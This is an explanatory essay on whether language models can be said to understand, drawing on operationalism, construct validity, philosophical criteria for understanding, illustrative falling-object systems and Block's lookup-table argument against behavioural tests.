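# Can "understanding" in language models be defined by tests, and what would a precise account of their internal computation require?

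## What is being asked when someone asks whether a language model understands?

A language model is a computer system that calculates which piece of text is likely to come next, and writes by repeating this calculation. Large language models (LLMs) run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People have long disputed whether these systems understand anything. The question matters in practice because a hospital or court that relies on a model's answers is counting on them to remain good in new cases. People often disagree before they consider any evidence, because they mean different things. They may be discussing a particular chatbot or the whole technology, and by "understanding" they may mean a grasp of grammar or the experience of standing in the rain.

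There is less doubt about what language models can produce than about whether they understand. The strongest models of late 2026 hold fluent conversations on almost any subject and write complex software. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reports that leading models match or exceed human scores on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (Mukunda, 2026) recalls that three years earlier the company was describing its models as good at grade-school mathematics. Such results have not ended the argument. Days after the announcement, the sociologist of science Harry Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they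 can't invent new language*, granted that computers solve mathematical problems but denied that they could make a genuine scientific discovery, arguing that discovery requires membership of a community that invents new language for unforeseen problems.

### How a language model works

A model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next:

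P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", a good model gives "be" the highest probability. The system writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text, and running the computation again on the longer text.

An artificial neural network performs the computation. It consists of simple units arranged in layers, with a number, called a weight, on each connection. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds them up, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The weights start out random. During training, an algorithm runs the network on a stretch of text, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Developers repeat this over a large part of the internet, often trillions of words. This stage, called pretraining,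 produces a network that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions.

Developers then train the network further on examples of prompts with good responses, so that it learns the format of a conversation. People rank alternative answers, and more training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Since about 2024, leading developers have also trained models heavily on reasoning tasks, mainly mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes out intermediate steps before answering, and training makes the kinds of steps that ended in correct answers more likely.

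Nearly all current LLMs are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer revises that list using information from other tokens, through an operation called attention. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets information about "class" flow into the numbers for "it". The numbers that the network computes internally while processing an input are its activations. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends, activations change with every input.

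People can rarely interpret a single activation, so researchers look for features, which are patterns or directions in the activations that correlate with some property of the input. A direction is a fixed list of weights for combining activations. If *a* is the list of activations at one point in the network and *d* is the list of weights, then in the simplest case the strength of the feature is *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a well-known feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered "I am the Golden Gate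 Bridge". The feature therefore helped produce the answer and was not just a by-product of the input.

### What the training objective leaves open

The goal used to train a system does not fully describe what the system does. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that because a network learned to predict the next token, predicting tokens is all it does, and it therefore cannot be reasoning or understanding. The argument also leaves out later training, which rewards things other than predicting the next word of a web page.

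Suppose the training text contains many sums. One set of weights might store each sum as a memorised string, and another might carry out addition. Both would put the right digits after "47 + 38 =" and score equally well in training on every sum in the text. The training objective determines what counts as success but places very little constraint on how the model achieves it. Beckmann and Queloz make the same point when they reject the picture of LLMs as mere counters of word sequences.

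The example is also a problem for someone who believes that models understand, because accurate prediction does not show that training found the adding network rather than the memorising one. Beckmann and Queloz accept that LLMs store some training text word for word and exploit shallow correlations, and they think that one model can do this on some tasks while using something more sophisticated on others. Millière and Buckner allow that the data and the objective plausibly limit what a model can learn, and they note that complexity theory gives provable bounds on what transformers can compute under given constraints. But within those limits, finding out how a network does its task requires studying the trained network.

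### Naming the system and the target

"Does it understand?" has two blanks in it. In 2026 Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, proposed that every such question should take the form "Does S understand T?", where S is the system and T the target, the thing the system is supposed to understand. A testable claim names both. (It also needs some account of what understanding consists in, such as internal structure or performance.)

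Naming the system is harder than it looks because "ChatGPT" can refer to several things. Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels and give parallel questions about people, which help show that the distinctions are ordinary.

| Level | What the system is | A question about machines | A parallel question about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A technique or design, before anyone trains a particular copy | Do transformer-based LLMs understand language? | Do humans, as a species, understand language? |
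| Trained | A particular network after training, with its weights frozen | Does GPT-3.5 understand English? | Do graduates of a certain language institute understand English? |
| Embedded | A trained system with resources it draws on while running, such as a search tool or a person's step-by-step prompts | Does GPT-4 understand logic problems, with a person guiding it? | Do graduates with pencil and paper understand first-order logic? |
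| Distributed | Several systems or resources taken as one unit | Do GPT-4 and the person guiding it, as a unit, understand logic problems? | Does the scientific community understand consciousness? |

The embedded and distributed questions can concern the same equipment. Suppose a person breaks a logic problem into steps and GPT-4 completes each one. On the embedded reading, the model understands the problem with the person's help, while on the distributed reading, the pair understands it and perhaps neither member does alone. People can easily later cite a demonstration that supports the distributed claim as evidence about the trained network by itself, which it is not. A commercial service with one name may also route different queries to different networks. A tester who cannot tell which network produced an answer should make the claim about the service.

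A question about understanding also needs to specify its target, meaning what the model is supposed to understand. In Harvard's *Does AI understand?*, Keyon Vafa, a researcher at the university, described a model that he and colleagues trained on street directions in Manhattan. It gave accurate directions 99% of the time, but the map they reconstructed from its routes contained invented roads and diagonal journeys across a rectangular grid. The model did very well if the target is "how to get from one address to another", but badly if it is "the layout of Manhattan". If the question is only whether the model "understands Manhattan", one person can correctly cite the 99% as evidence that it does, and another can correctly cite the map as evidence that it doesn't.

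The sentence "LLMs understand language" can be taken apart in the same way. Here are three narrower claims that someone might have in mind:

1. GPT-4 has a grasp of English verb agreement, including cases where other nouns stand between the subject and the verb.
2. GPT-4, with a person prompting it step by step, understands what follows from the clauses of a tenancy agreement.
3. Transformers trained on text alone understand what words refer to in the world.

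The agreement claim concerns a trained system and one rule of grammar. Linguists test such claims by giving a model "The keys to the cabinet" and checking whether it assigns "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearer noun, "cabinet", is singular. According to Millière and Buckner, a large body of this work finds that modern models are sensitive to sentence structure. These findings are little evidence for or against the tenancy claim, which concerns an embedded system and inference, because a model could get every verb agreement in the contract right and still be wrong about who pays for a burst pipe.

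The claim about reference, by contrast, concerns base systems, which are a whole class of networks, so it must specify whether it means some or all of them. One clear success would establish that some text-trained transformer can achieve reference, but one clear failure would refute only the claim that all of them can. The kind of meaning involved is also in dispute. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) sorts existing positions partly by whether they attribute meaning to LLMs, chatbots trained on feedback, or both, and partly by whether that meaning is inferential (a matter of what follows from what) or referential (a matter of which things words pick out). Of the sixteen possible combinations, Søgaard has seen people argue for only five. Someone can consistently accept the agreement claim, suspend judgement on the tenancy claim and reject the claim about reference, but they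 would have no good yes-or-no answer to "do LLMs understand language?"

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A target always covers more cases than anyone has tested. The choice of test cases therefore matters, especially how they relate to the training data. In-distribution inputs are like those a system was trained on, while out-of-distribution inputs differ from them systematically.

A test question can be new to a model and still be in-distribution. Suppose an engineer trains a network on a random half of all sums of two three-digit numbers and tests it on the other half. The test sums are new to the network but in-distribution, because they come from the same pool as the training sums. Sums of six-digit numbers would be out-of-distribution. A network that had learned patterns specific to three-digit sums might get every three-digit test sum right and fail on six-digit sums, while a network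 that had learned addition as a general procedure should have a fair chance on both.

Much of the more careful scepticism about LLMs concerns this difference. Such sceptics accept that models do more than recite, but hold that they succeed by interpolating between familiar examples and don't generalise reliably beyond them. This view can be tested, and some results count against a sweeping version of it. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which researchers trained models only on text where subjects and verbs were adjacent. The models still got subject-verb agreement right in new sentences with many words between the two. The researchers could be confident that these sentences were out-of-distribution in the relevant respect because they had controlled the training text.

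With a commercial LLM, nobody outside the company is in that position. The training text covers a good part of what people have written, and developers often keep its contents private. Similarity is also hard to define. A chess position may appear in no recorded game and still resemble positions from thousands of them in structure. So a report that a model failed or succeeded "out of distribution" is not very informative unless it specifies how the inputs differed from the training data.

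### How divided opinion is

Surveys show that researchers are split, though the numbers depend heavily on the system and the target named in the question. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a May and June 2022 survey of specialists in natural language processing, the field that builds software for handling language. The survey drew answers from 327 active researchers, about 5% of those eligible. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language in a non-trivial sense. Agreement was 61% in the United States and 31% in Europe. Overall agreement rose to 67% for models with access to images and other kinds of data. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure understanding even in principle.

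Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and asked people to answer according to how they thought the field should use the word. Their question also allowed for any text-trained model that might ever exist, so a respondent could agree while believing that no model of 2022 understood anything, and no failure by an existing model could have proved that respondent wrong.

A later survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), asked about systems already in use. It gathered complete responses from 303 researchers in several fields between November 2024 and January 2025. About 29% called current LLM-based systems intelligent, and 36% marked language understanding as something the systems lacked. Højer and colleagues read the 36% as a change since the even split of 2022. That reading is weak because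 the two surveys asked about different systems, and leaving a box unticked does not necessarily mean the respondent thinks a system has the ability. For example, 47% of respondents did not mark even embodiment, meaning a place in the physical world, as lacking in systems like ChatGPT. The answers also predate the strongest models of late 2026 by about two years.

In September 2026 the magazine *Undark* asked five experts about machine intelligence, a question related to understanding. Antipov (2026) summarises their replies in Russian in *А ИИ вообще разумен?*. The linguist Emily Bender sees no convincing signs of thought in the models and holds that skill with words does not prove a grasp of their meaning. The computer scientist Anima Anandkumar defines intelligence as learning from data and adapting to surroundings, and concludes that machines have it. The psychologist Alison Gopnik doubts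 that intelligence is a single capacity. Bender and Anandkumar could agree on every existing measurement of a model and still disagree about whether it is intelligent.

In *What Does the 'I' in AI Really Mean?*, Downes (2026) rightly complains that the experts who call human and machine intelligence fundamentally different never explain what makes the difference, such as how humans attach meaning to words. Anandkumar defines intelligence as learning from data and adapting to one's surroundings, but this is too broad because it includes a thermostat that learns a household's routine. An agreed test might help, but 62% of the researchers who answered Højer and colleagues' survey did not think an adequate test of intelligence exists.

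## Can understanding be defined by a test?

Even when a question specifies a system and what it is supposed to understand, someone still has to decide what counts as understanding. One option is to pick a test and stipulate that "understands" means passing it. The Winograd Schema Challenge, for example, asks what a pronoun refers to. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. A computer scientist could declare that a model understands English if it gets 90% of such questions right, and anyone could then check a particular model by running the test. Physicists and psychologists argued for decades over whether scientists can define their terms this way, and most settled for something weaker.

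### Defining a concept by its measurement

The Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had reached before. The existing gauges broke down at these pressures, so he had to devise new ways of measuring pressure before he could say how high it was (*Operationalism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009). He was also impressed by Einstein's discovery that "these two distant events happened at the same time" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies how to check it.

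Bridgman (1927) argued in *The Logic of Modern Physics* that "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", a doctrine that became known as operationalism. On this view, to know what "length" means is to know how to measure it. But people measure a house by laying a rod along it, and a large piece of land by sighting on distant points and calculating from the angles. Bridgman concluded that these are strictly two concepts, which he called tactual and optical length, and that they share a name only because nobody has found a difference between their results. He also held that a concept has no meaning if nobody can carry out any relevant operation. He therefore called Newton's absolute time, which supposedly flows regardless of anything external, meaningless rather than non-existent.

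Defining understanding by a test might appeal to someone tired of arguments about language models. If a critic grants that a model would pass every possible test but still denies that it understands, an operationalist can ask what procedure would detect the missing ingredient. If there is none, the operationalist concludes that the denial has no content.

Defining understanding by a test causes trouble when there is more than one test. Researchers also test models by asking whether one sentence follows from another. This procedure differs from asking what a pronoun refers to, so on Bridgman's principle it defines a different concept, and a reworded version of either test might define yet another. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that physics would end up with endless concepts of length and temperature, when one of its aims is a simple and unified account of nature. This did not persuade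 Bridgman, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought scientists should have to demonstrate that two procedures measure the same thing rather than assume it.

Hempel's objection is mostly about convenience. A more serious objection is that if a test defines a concept, it can't measure that concept badly. The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out that a strict operationalist has no reason to ask whether a method of measurement is valid, because it is valid by convention. Yet tests of understanding can be bad. Trott, in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, describes a set of inference questions in which particular words were clues to the answers. The language model BERT did well by exploiting these words, and its score fell to chance when researchers removed them. The natural conclusion is that the original test was faulty, but a strict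 operationalist would have to say that BERT had the kind of understanding defined by the first test and lacked the kind defined by the second.

Another possible test is to ask the system whether it understands. Defays (2026) reports in *Forms of Understanding in Artificial Intelligence* that ChatGPT answered "No" in February 2026 when asked whether it understood the text it generated. Developers train chatbots in what to say about themselves, so a company could probably reverse this answer with some extra training. If the test defined understanding, that training would make the chatbot understand.

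Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his formula was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". Even the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who wanted psychologists to study observable behaviour, wrote in *Cumulative Record* that the formula "cannot be taken literally".

Some sceptics about language models make the opposite mistake to operationalists, who can never fault a test. These sceptics hold that models cannot understand language because they lack something that understanding requires by definition, a view Trott calls "axiomatic rejection". They must therefore conclude that any test a model passes is a bad test of understanding, even if psychologists have long accepted it for people, so no test result could count as evidence against their view. Trott allows that understanding might have requirements that don't show up in behaviour, but asks anyone who proposes one to say exactly what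 would satisfy it. Otherwise the sceptic can keep changing the requirement as models improve.

Bridgman usefully warned that a concept established in one range of cases does not automatically extend to another. Law examiners know from long experience what else people with high marks on the bar exam can do. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4 can score within the top 10% on that exam, but the score may not reflect the general ability it indicates in a law graduate, and it certainly doesn't reflect any experience of legal practice. The link between marks and other abilities or experience has to be checked again for models, even though the exam questions are the same.

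### Using tests as evidence

In 1950, the philosopher of science Rudolf Carnap described a more modest kind of definition called explication, which replaces a vague concept with an exact one for some purpose. The new concept should also be reasonably simple, similar to the old one in most cases, and fruitful, meaning useful for stating general laws. For example, "fish" once included whales, but zoologists narrowed it to cold-blooded animals with gills because these have more in common with each other than sea creatures in general do.

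An explication of "understands" can be good or bad, even though it can't be true or false. For example, the definition "says that it understands when asked" is exact and simple but hardly fruitful, because a chatbot's answer predicts very little else about what it can do. People can also use different definitions for different purposes, as long as they say which one they are using.

Psychologists needed something further, because they wanted to study traits such as anxiety before they knew exactly what those traits were. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as an attribute that people are assumed to have and that test results are assumed to reflect. A test has construct validity if it measures the construct that its users say it measures. One psychologist had treated a rat's hunger as the time since its last feeding. Cronbach and Meehl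 replied that a theorist who means a bodily need for food would reject this definition, because it ignores how much energy the rat has used. The time since feeding is evidence of hunger, but it can sometimes be misleading.

Their main example of how such evidence accumulates is an imagined test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none.) A tester can use X to predict sweating without any theory, but to claim that X measures proneness to anxiety, the tester has to deal with rival explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. So the tester gathers more results. Scores on X correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career goals.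 This pattern fits the anxiety theory but not the ambition theory.

Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the system of laws that links a construct to other constructs and to observations. At least some of these laws must involve something observable. If predictions from the laws succeed, the tester may keep using the construct but has not proved it correct. If they fail repeatedly, the tester can no longer claim that the test measures the construct.

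This approach explains how a test can become more trustworthy than the standard people first judged it by. People used to judge temperature by touch, and mercury thermometers matched touch only roughly. But thermometers gave more regular results (samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading), and a theory of molecular motion later explained why they worked. People now trust a thermometer over their hands when the two differ. A good theory of understanding might likewise give people reason to reject some of the impressions they form while chatting with a model.

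On this approach, the claim that a model understands English verb agreement has several expected consequences. The model should prefer "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", and it should also choose the right verb when the nouns are invented. Its accuracy should not depend much on how often a phrase appeared in its training text. If the model has only memorised phrases, it should do badly with invented nouns, and its accuracy should depend heavily on phrase frequency. Results on these two points are therefore much better evidence than results on another hundred ordinary sentences.

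Evidence from a network only persuades people who accept roughly the same network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" only for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same result can convince one of them that a test measures aggressiveness and convince the other that it does not. Someone who thinks understanding requires a body and someone who thinks it requires good inferences could likewise disagree about whether a test measures understanding. Validating a test this way is also laborious. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's recommendations, which leaves the validity of many popular measures unknown. Tests of language models are much newer, and there is little reason to expect that they have been validated any better.

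The only part of operationalism that remains is the demand for an operational criterion, a rule specifying which observations would count for or against applying a word. The rule need not equate those observations with the word's meaning.

### Constituting and indicating

If a test score is evidence, it must be evidence of something other than the score. A high body temperature constitutes a fever, because that is what a fever is. A thermometer reading only indicates a fever, and it can be wrong if the thermometer is faulty. Likewise, a fact constitutes understanding if it is what understanding consists of, and indicates understanding if it is only evidence that understanding is present.

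Chen and colleagues invented two systems to show why this matters. Each takes a number of seconds and returns how far an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP is a lookup table, meaning that it stores an answer for each input and computes nothing. Its answers come from observations of falling objects. EQUATION calculates the distance from a formula:

d = ½ × g × t²

Here *d* is the distance, *t* is the time and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. The formula ignores air resistance, so EQUATION can be less accurate than LOOK-UP when LOOK-UP has an entry for the given time. In an imagined assessment, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

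Two imagined scientists accept these figures but still disagree. Dr Benchmark thinks that performance on the assessment is at least part of what understanding is, and concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects more deeply. Dr Decode thinks that performance is only indirect evidence of understanding, and prefers EQUATION because its internal structure captures something about how the distances arise. Running the assessment again would not settle their disagreement, since they already agree about the scores.

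Dr Decode holds that understanding consists in a system's internal representations, algorithms or other internal properties. This is a model-based account, where "model" means a model of the target inside the system, not a language model. It is hard to say which internal properties count and how to detect them. Nobody can read a trained network the way anyone can read EQUATION's formula, and Chen and colleagues warn that the available techniques apply under limited conditions and can be unreliable.

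A system might also contain the right information without using it. Suppose someone's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation, but the person kept misapplying it. Most people would hesitate to say this person understood the law. A defender of the model-based account can require the representation to affect behaviour, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature did in Claude 3 Sonnet. That requirement seems right, but it makes understanding depend partly on what the system does.

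On an ability-based account, understanding is the ability to do certain things. Behaviourists held views of this kind, and the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation, also suggests one. This account differs from operationalism because an ability extends to cases that nobody has tested, so a score on a particular test is only evidence of the ability.

Dr Benchmark could therefore come to favour EQUATION without adopting Dr Decode's account. Suppose LOOK-UP has entries only for whole seconds, and someone asks both systems how far an object falls in 2.5 seconds. LOOK-UP has no answer, while EQUATION gives 30.6 metres, which is close to the true distance for a dense object. If understanding falling objects means being able to predict falls in general, EQUATION may well understand them better despite its lower score.

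On ability-based accounts, it is hard to say which ability a set of test results reveals. EQUATION's successes might show an understanding of falling objects in general, or only of medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. Further tests can narrow this down, but any claim about an ability goes beyond the cases tested. Results can also misrepresent a system's competence, meaning what it is able to do, because they record only its performance under particular test conditions. A confusing question can hide competence, and training aimed at a test can raise the performance of a system with little competence. Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that holds conversations using stored replies. So even someone who thinks understanding is an ability has good reason to look inside a system, because knowing how it produced its past answers helps predict future ones.

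Some philosophers also require that a system have a certain causal history or conscious experience. An account of understanding still needs to specify which abilities or internal properties the system must have, and three proposals do this in enough detail to apply to a machine.

### Following and giving explanations

The philosopher Alison Hills proposed a criterion in 2016 for understanding why something is the case. Let *p* be a fact and *q* the reason for it. On Hills's account, someone who understands why *p* believes that *p*, believes that *q* is why *p*, and can in suitable circumstances do six things:

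1. follow another person's explanation of why *p*;
2. explain why *p* in their own words;
3. conclude that *p*, or that *p* is probable, from the information that *q*;
4. conclude that a similar fact *p′* holds, or probably holds, from the information that a similar reason *q′* holds;
5. give *q* as the explanation when told that *p*;
6. give *q′* as the explanation when told that *p′*.

Suppose a tenancy agreement makes tenants pay for damage they cause and the landlord pay for everything else. Let *p* be that the tenant must pay for a broken window, and *q* that the tenant broke it. A tester could ask a language model to explain why the tenant must pay, to find the flaw in a bad explanation, and to work out who pays from a description of the damage. The tester would then change the case to one in which a storm has blown tiles off the roof. The changed cases matter most, because a model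 might have memorised a stock explanation of the familiar one. Hills's criterion doesn't fix how similar the new cases must be, so the tester must decide and report this. The criterion's requirement of belief is also a problem, because philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs. For accounts that treat understanding as a kind of knowledge, Chen and colleagues suggest that representations with similar explanatory content could take the place of beliefs.

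LOOK-UP and EQUATION both do badly by this standard. They only produce numbers, so they can't follow or give an explanation. LOOK-UP can go from "it fell for three seconds" to a distance if it has that entry. EQUATION can do the same for similar times, which gives it something like the fourth ability, but this small advantage gives Dr Decode little support. A chatbot that explained falling clearly but got the arithmetic wrong would have more of the six abilities than either.

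### Saying what would have been different

James Woodward, another philosopher of science, bases understanding on the ability to answer questions of the form "What if things had been different?" Suppose that one quantity, Y, may depend on another, X. A system meets the criterion over a range of values of X if it can say what Y would have been for each value, including values that would have left Y unchanged. Here is how the two imaginary systems would respond to four such questions, if LOOK-UP again has entries only for whole seconds:

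| Question | LOOK-UP | EQUATION |
|---|---|---|
| What if the object had fallen for 2 seconds? | Gives the measured distance, including the effect of air | Gives 19.6 metres, which is slightly too far |
| What if it had fallen for 2.5 seconds? | Has no answer | Gives 30.6 metres |
| What if it had fallen for 2 seconds with no air? | Gives the same measurement as before, which is too short | Gives 19.6 metres, which is correct |
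| What if it had fallen for 2 seconds on the Moon? | Gives the measurement made on Earth | Gives 19.6 metres, which is wrong |

EQUATION does better when the time changes, but neither system can take air or gravity as an input. EQUATION gets the question about air right only because its formula always leaves air out. A person could set *g* to the Moon's value of about 1.6 and get the correct answer of 3.2 metres, but that person would be supplying the knowledge that gravity differs on the Moon, so EQUATION alone should not get credit for the result.

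A tester can put such questions to a language model in words, but the model may have seen the answers in textbooks. It is safer to invent a law, such as one in which the distance an object falls grows with the cube of the time. Doubling the time would then multiply the distance by eight, whereas a model repeating the usual physics would answer four. The test should also include changes that make no difference, such as painting the object blue, because a model might treat every change as important. The tester should list the quantities and the range of changes in advance, because a model can be right about the effect of time and wrong about the effect of gravity, and "it understands falling objects" doesn't specify which it gets right.

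### Compressing information

In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld describes a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire logic proof for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten one line. An experienced logician remembers the main idea and some general methods, and can reconstruct the rest. Wilkenfeld argues that understanding is having a small representation and being able to generate a lot of useful information from it.

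The exact criterion is comparative. One person understands something better than another, in a given context, to the extent that they have a representation, and a process for using it, that can generate more information of a kind useful in that context from an accurate and shorter description. To measure length, Wilkenfeld borrows an idea from statistics called minimum description length, which adds two quantities:

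total length = L(H) + L(D | H)

*H* is a hypothesis about some data *D*. L(H) is the length of the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the length of the extra information needed to recover *D* exactly from *H*.

Suppose that the assessment has 100 questions and that each answer takes 20 bits (binary digits) to store. LOOK-UP's table then takes 2,000 bits. It also needs corrections for its 17 wrong answers, and each correction takes 27 bits, 7 to identify the question and 20 for the right answer. The total is 2,000 + 17 × 27 = 2,459 bits. If EQUATION's formula takes 100 bits, then with 24 corrections its total is 100 + 24 × 27 = 748 bits. This is less than a third of LOOK-UP's total, even though EQUATION needs more corrections.

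The 100-bit formula would lose to a 60-bit table if there were only three questions, all of which LOOK-UP got right. Wilkenfeld accepts a similar consequence when someone fits a curve to 22 data points. If the person wants to understand only those points, a very complicated curve can give more understanding than a simple curve with a list of errors. The simple curve is better for understanding how the points fit into the wider world, because it predicts new data better.

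Wilkenfeld offers this as an account of understanding in people, and does not think that every method of compressing a file would count, so applying it to language models is an extension. The criterion is easiest to apply to small networks. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and a plain table of their sums, at 11 bits each, would take about 8.9 million bits. If a network with only one million bits of weights gets every sum right, it can't be storing that table, so it must be using some regularity in the sums. Large language models have room to memorise a great deal, and their total size doesn't show how much of it they devote to addition. Applying the criterion to them would require detailed knowledge of their internal computation.

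Outside help also complicates defining understanding by a test. Wilkenfeld gives people no credit for calculations their computers do, though those people may still understand what the results mean. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that sends every sum to a calculator gets little credit for understanding addition.

### Degrees and kinds of understanding

Each of these criteria can be met to different degrees, because a system can handle more or fewer explanations, answer a wider or narrower range of questions, or compress information more or less. Chen and colleagues describe what depth might mean on the broader accounts. On a model-based account, a system with Newton's laws of motion could understand the planets more deeply than one with only Kepler's laws, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's more basic ones. On an ability-based account, deeper understanding means better or broader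 performance. These can conflict, as when LOOK-UP is more accurate on familiar times but EQUATION covers more times, so there may be no single scale for ranking two systems.

Even with a single scale, someone has to decide how much understanding is enough. Wilkenfeld says that a teacher with a PhD in philosophy understands logic by the standards of most conversations, but perhaps not by the standards of a committee comparing that teacher with Alfred Tarski, one of the great logicians. This flexibility is harmless if people say which standard they are using. If they don't, one person can claim that almost any program understands "to some degree" while another denies that it "really" understands, and no test result could show either of them to be wrong.

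Pluralists go further and hold that "understanding" has several senses, so a system can understand something in one sense but not in another. Defays distinguishes four: linking words to things in the world, grasping how concepts relate to each other, grasping people's intentions and acting suitably, and knowing from experience what something is like. According to Defays, language models are strong at relating concepts, weak at linking words to the world, and able to at least approximate a grasp of intentions, but they have no understanding from experience. The philosopher David Chalmers instead distinguishes being able to explain something, being able to use it, and having the feeling of understanding it.

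Showing that the abilities on lists like these are separate is harder than listing them. Defays suggests that several of the four may be degrees of one thing, since a model seems to acquire them all by mastering language. That isn't a strong reason to merge them, since children learn reading and spelling in the same lessons and some become good at only one. Testing many models to see whether those that do better on one ability also do better on the others would be more informative. Cronbach and Meehl recommend this kind of comparison for deciding whether to split a construct into parts, and Bridgman wanted roughly the same check before people gave two measurements the same name.

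One risk of pluralism is that someone can see the results first and then choose whichever sense of "understanding" fits them. A tester can avoid this by choosing the sense before the test, based on how the answer will be used. Chen and colleagues suggest that performance matters most when people use a system as a tool, but internal structure may matter more when they study a chess program to learn its strategies. They think a system's history and experience could matter more when it serves as a therapist or companion than when it serves as a tool.

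## Can right answers alone show understanding?

A tester who has chosen a sense of "understanding" must still work out how much a good score proves. The mathematician Alan Turing thought that machines should be judged by their answers. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with whether a machine could pass what people now call the Turing test. He thought that settling the original question by studying how people use the words would make it a matter for an opinion poll. In the usual version of the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person in separate rooms for a fixed time, such as an hour. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which.

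### The strongest behavioural criterion

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against the idea that behaviour settles whether something is intelligent. He first made the idea as strong as he could. A machine might pass the test once by luck, so he required a disposition to pass it whenever someone gives it.

Block then removed the judge, supposing for the sake of argument that someone could define a "sensible" reply without relying on a judge's impressions. Judges are easy to fool. A program of about 200 lines by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind about their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private. Judges can also be prejudiced, and might reject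 an intelligent machine because it has a mechanical style.

Finally, Block replaced the disposition with a capacity, since an intelligent person may be paralysed or prefer to act stupid. The resulting criterion is that a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. By "intelligent" Block meant roughly "having thought or reason", but the criterion can easily be applied to understanding. It is much more demanding than any real test because it also covers all the questions nobody has asked.

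### A machine that stores every conversation

Block argued that even this criterion fails. His argument goes as follows:

1. English has a finite number of words, so two parties could type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour.
2. In principle, a large team of programmers could list every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible.
3. A simple machine could use the list to converse. When the judge types a remark, it finds the stored conversations that start with that remark, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge replies, it finds the conversations that start with those three lines, and so on.
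4. This machine has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything that anyone can type in an hour.
5. It has no intelligence, because the programmers thought of all its replies in advance.
6. Therefore, the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence.

The machine is a lookup table like LOOK-UP, with conversations in place of falling objects. A defender of the behavioural criterion will probably say that the machine is intelligent, and may accuse Block of redefining the word. Block replied with a story in which Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both, but only by copying each one's moves against the other. People who learn this stop taking the games as evidence that Jones is a genius, without changing what they mean by "genius".

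Another objection is that if the conversation machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers, so does the intelligence of every machine that people build. Block answered that if programmers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its solutions would be its own. But when the conversation machine makes a clever pun, it is repeating one that a programmer wrote. The same distinction applies to language models. If a model copies a joke from a web page, the wit belongs to whoever wrote the page, but copying can't explain a joke that nobody had written before.

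Block's argument allows that a system could be intelligent without working like a human brain. He imagined Martians who behave like people but whose minds work very differently, and thought it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument excludes only one way of producing answers, so it doesn't support the claim that language models can't understand because they aren't built like us.

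### How large the table would have to be

A language model might have a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The number of possible texts that are 200 tokens long, or roughly 150 English words, is then:

50,000²⁰⁰ ≈ (10^4.7)²⁰⁰ = 10⁹⁴⁰

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each can store 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Most of the 10⁹⁴⁰ texts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each position, there would still be 10²⁰⁰ texts. Block considered a similar estimate for his own machine. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations.

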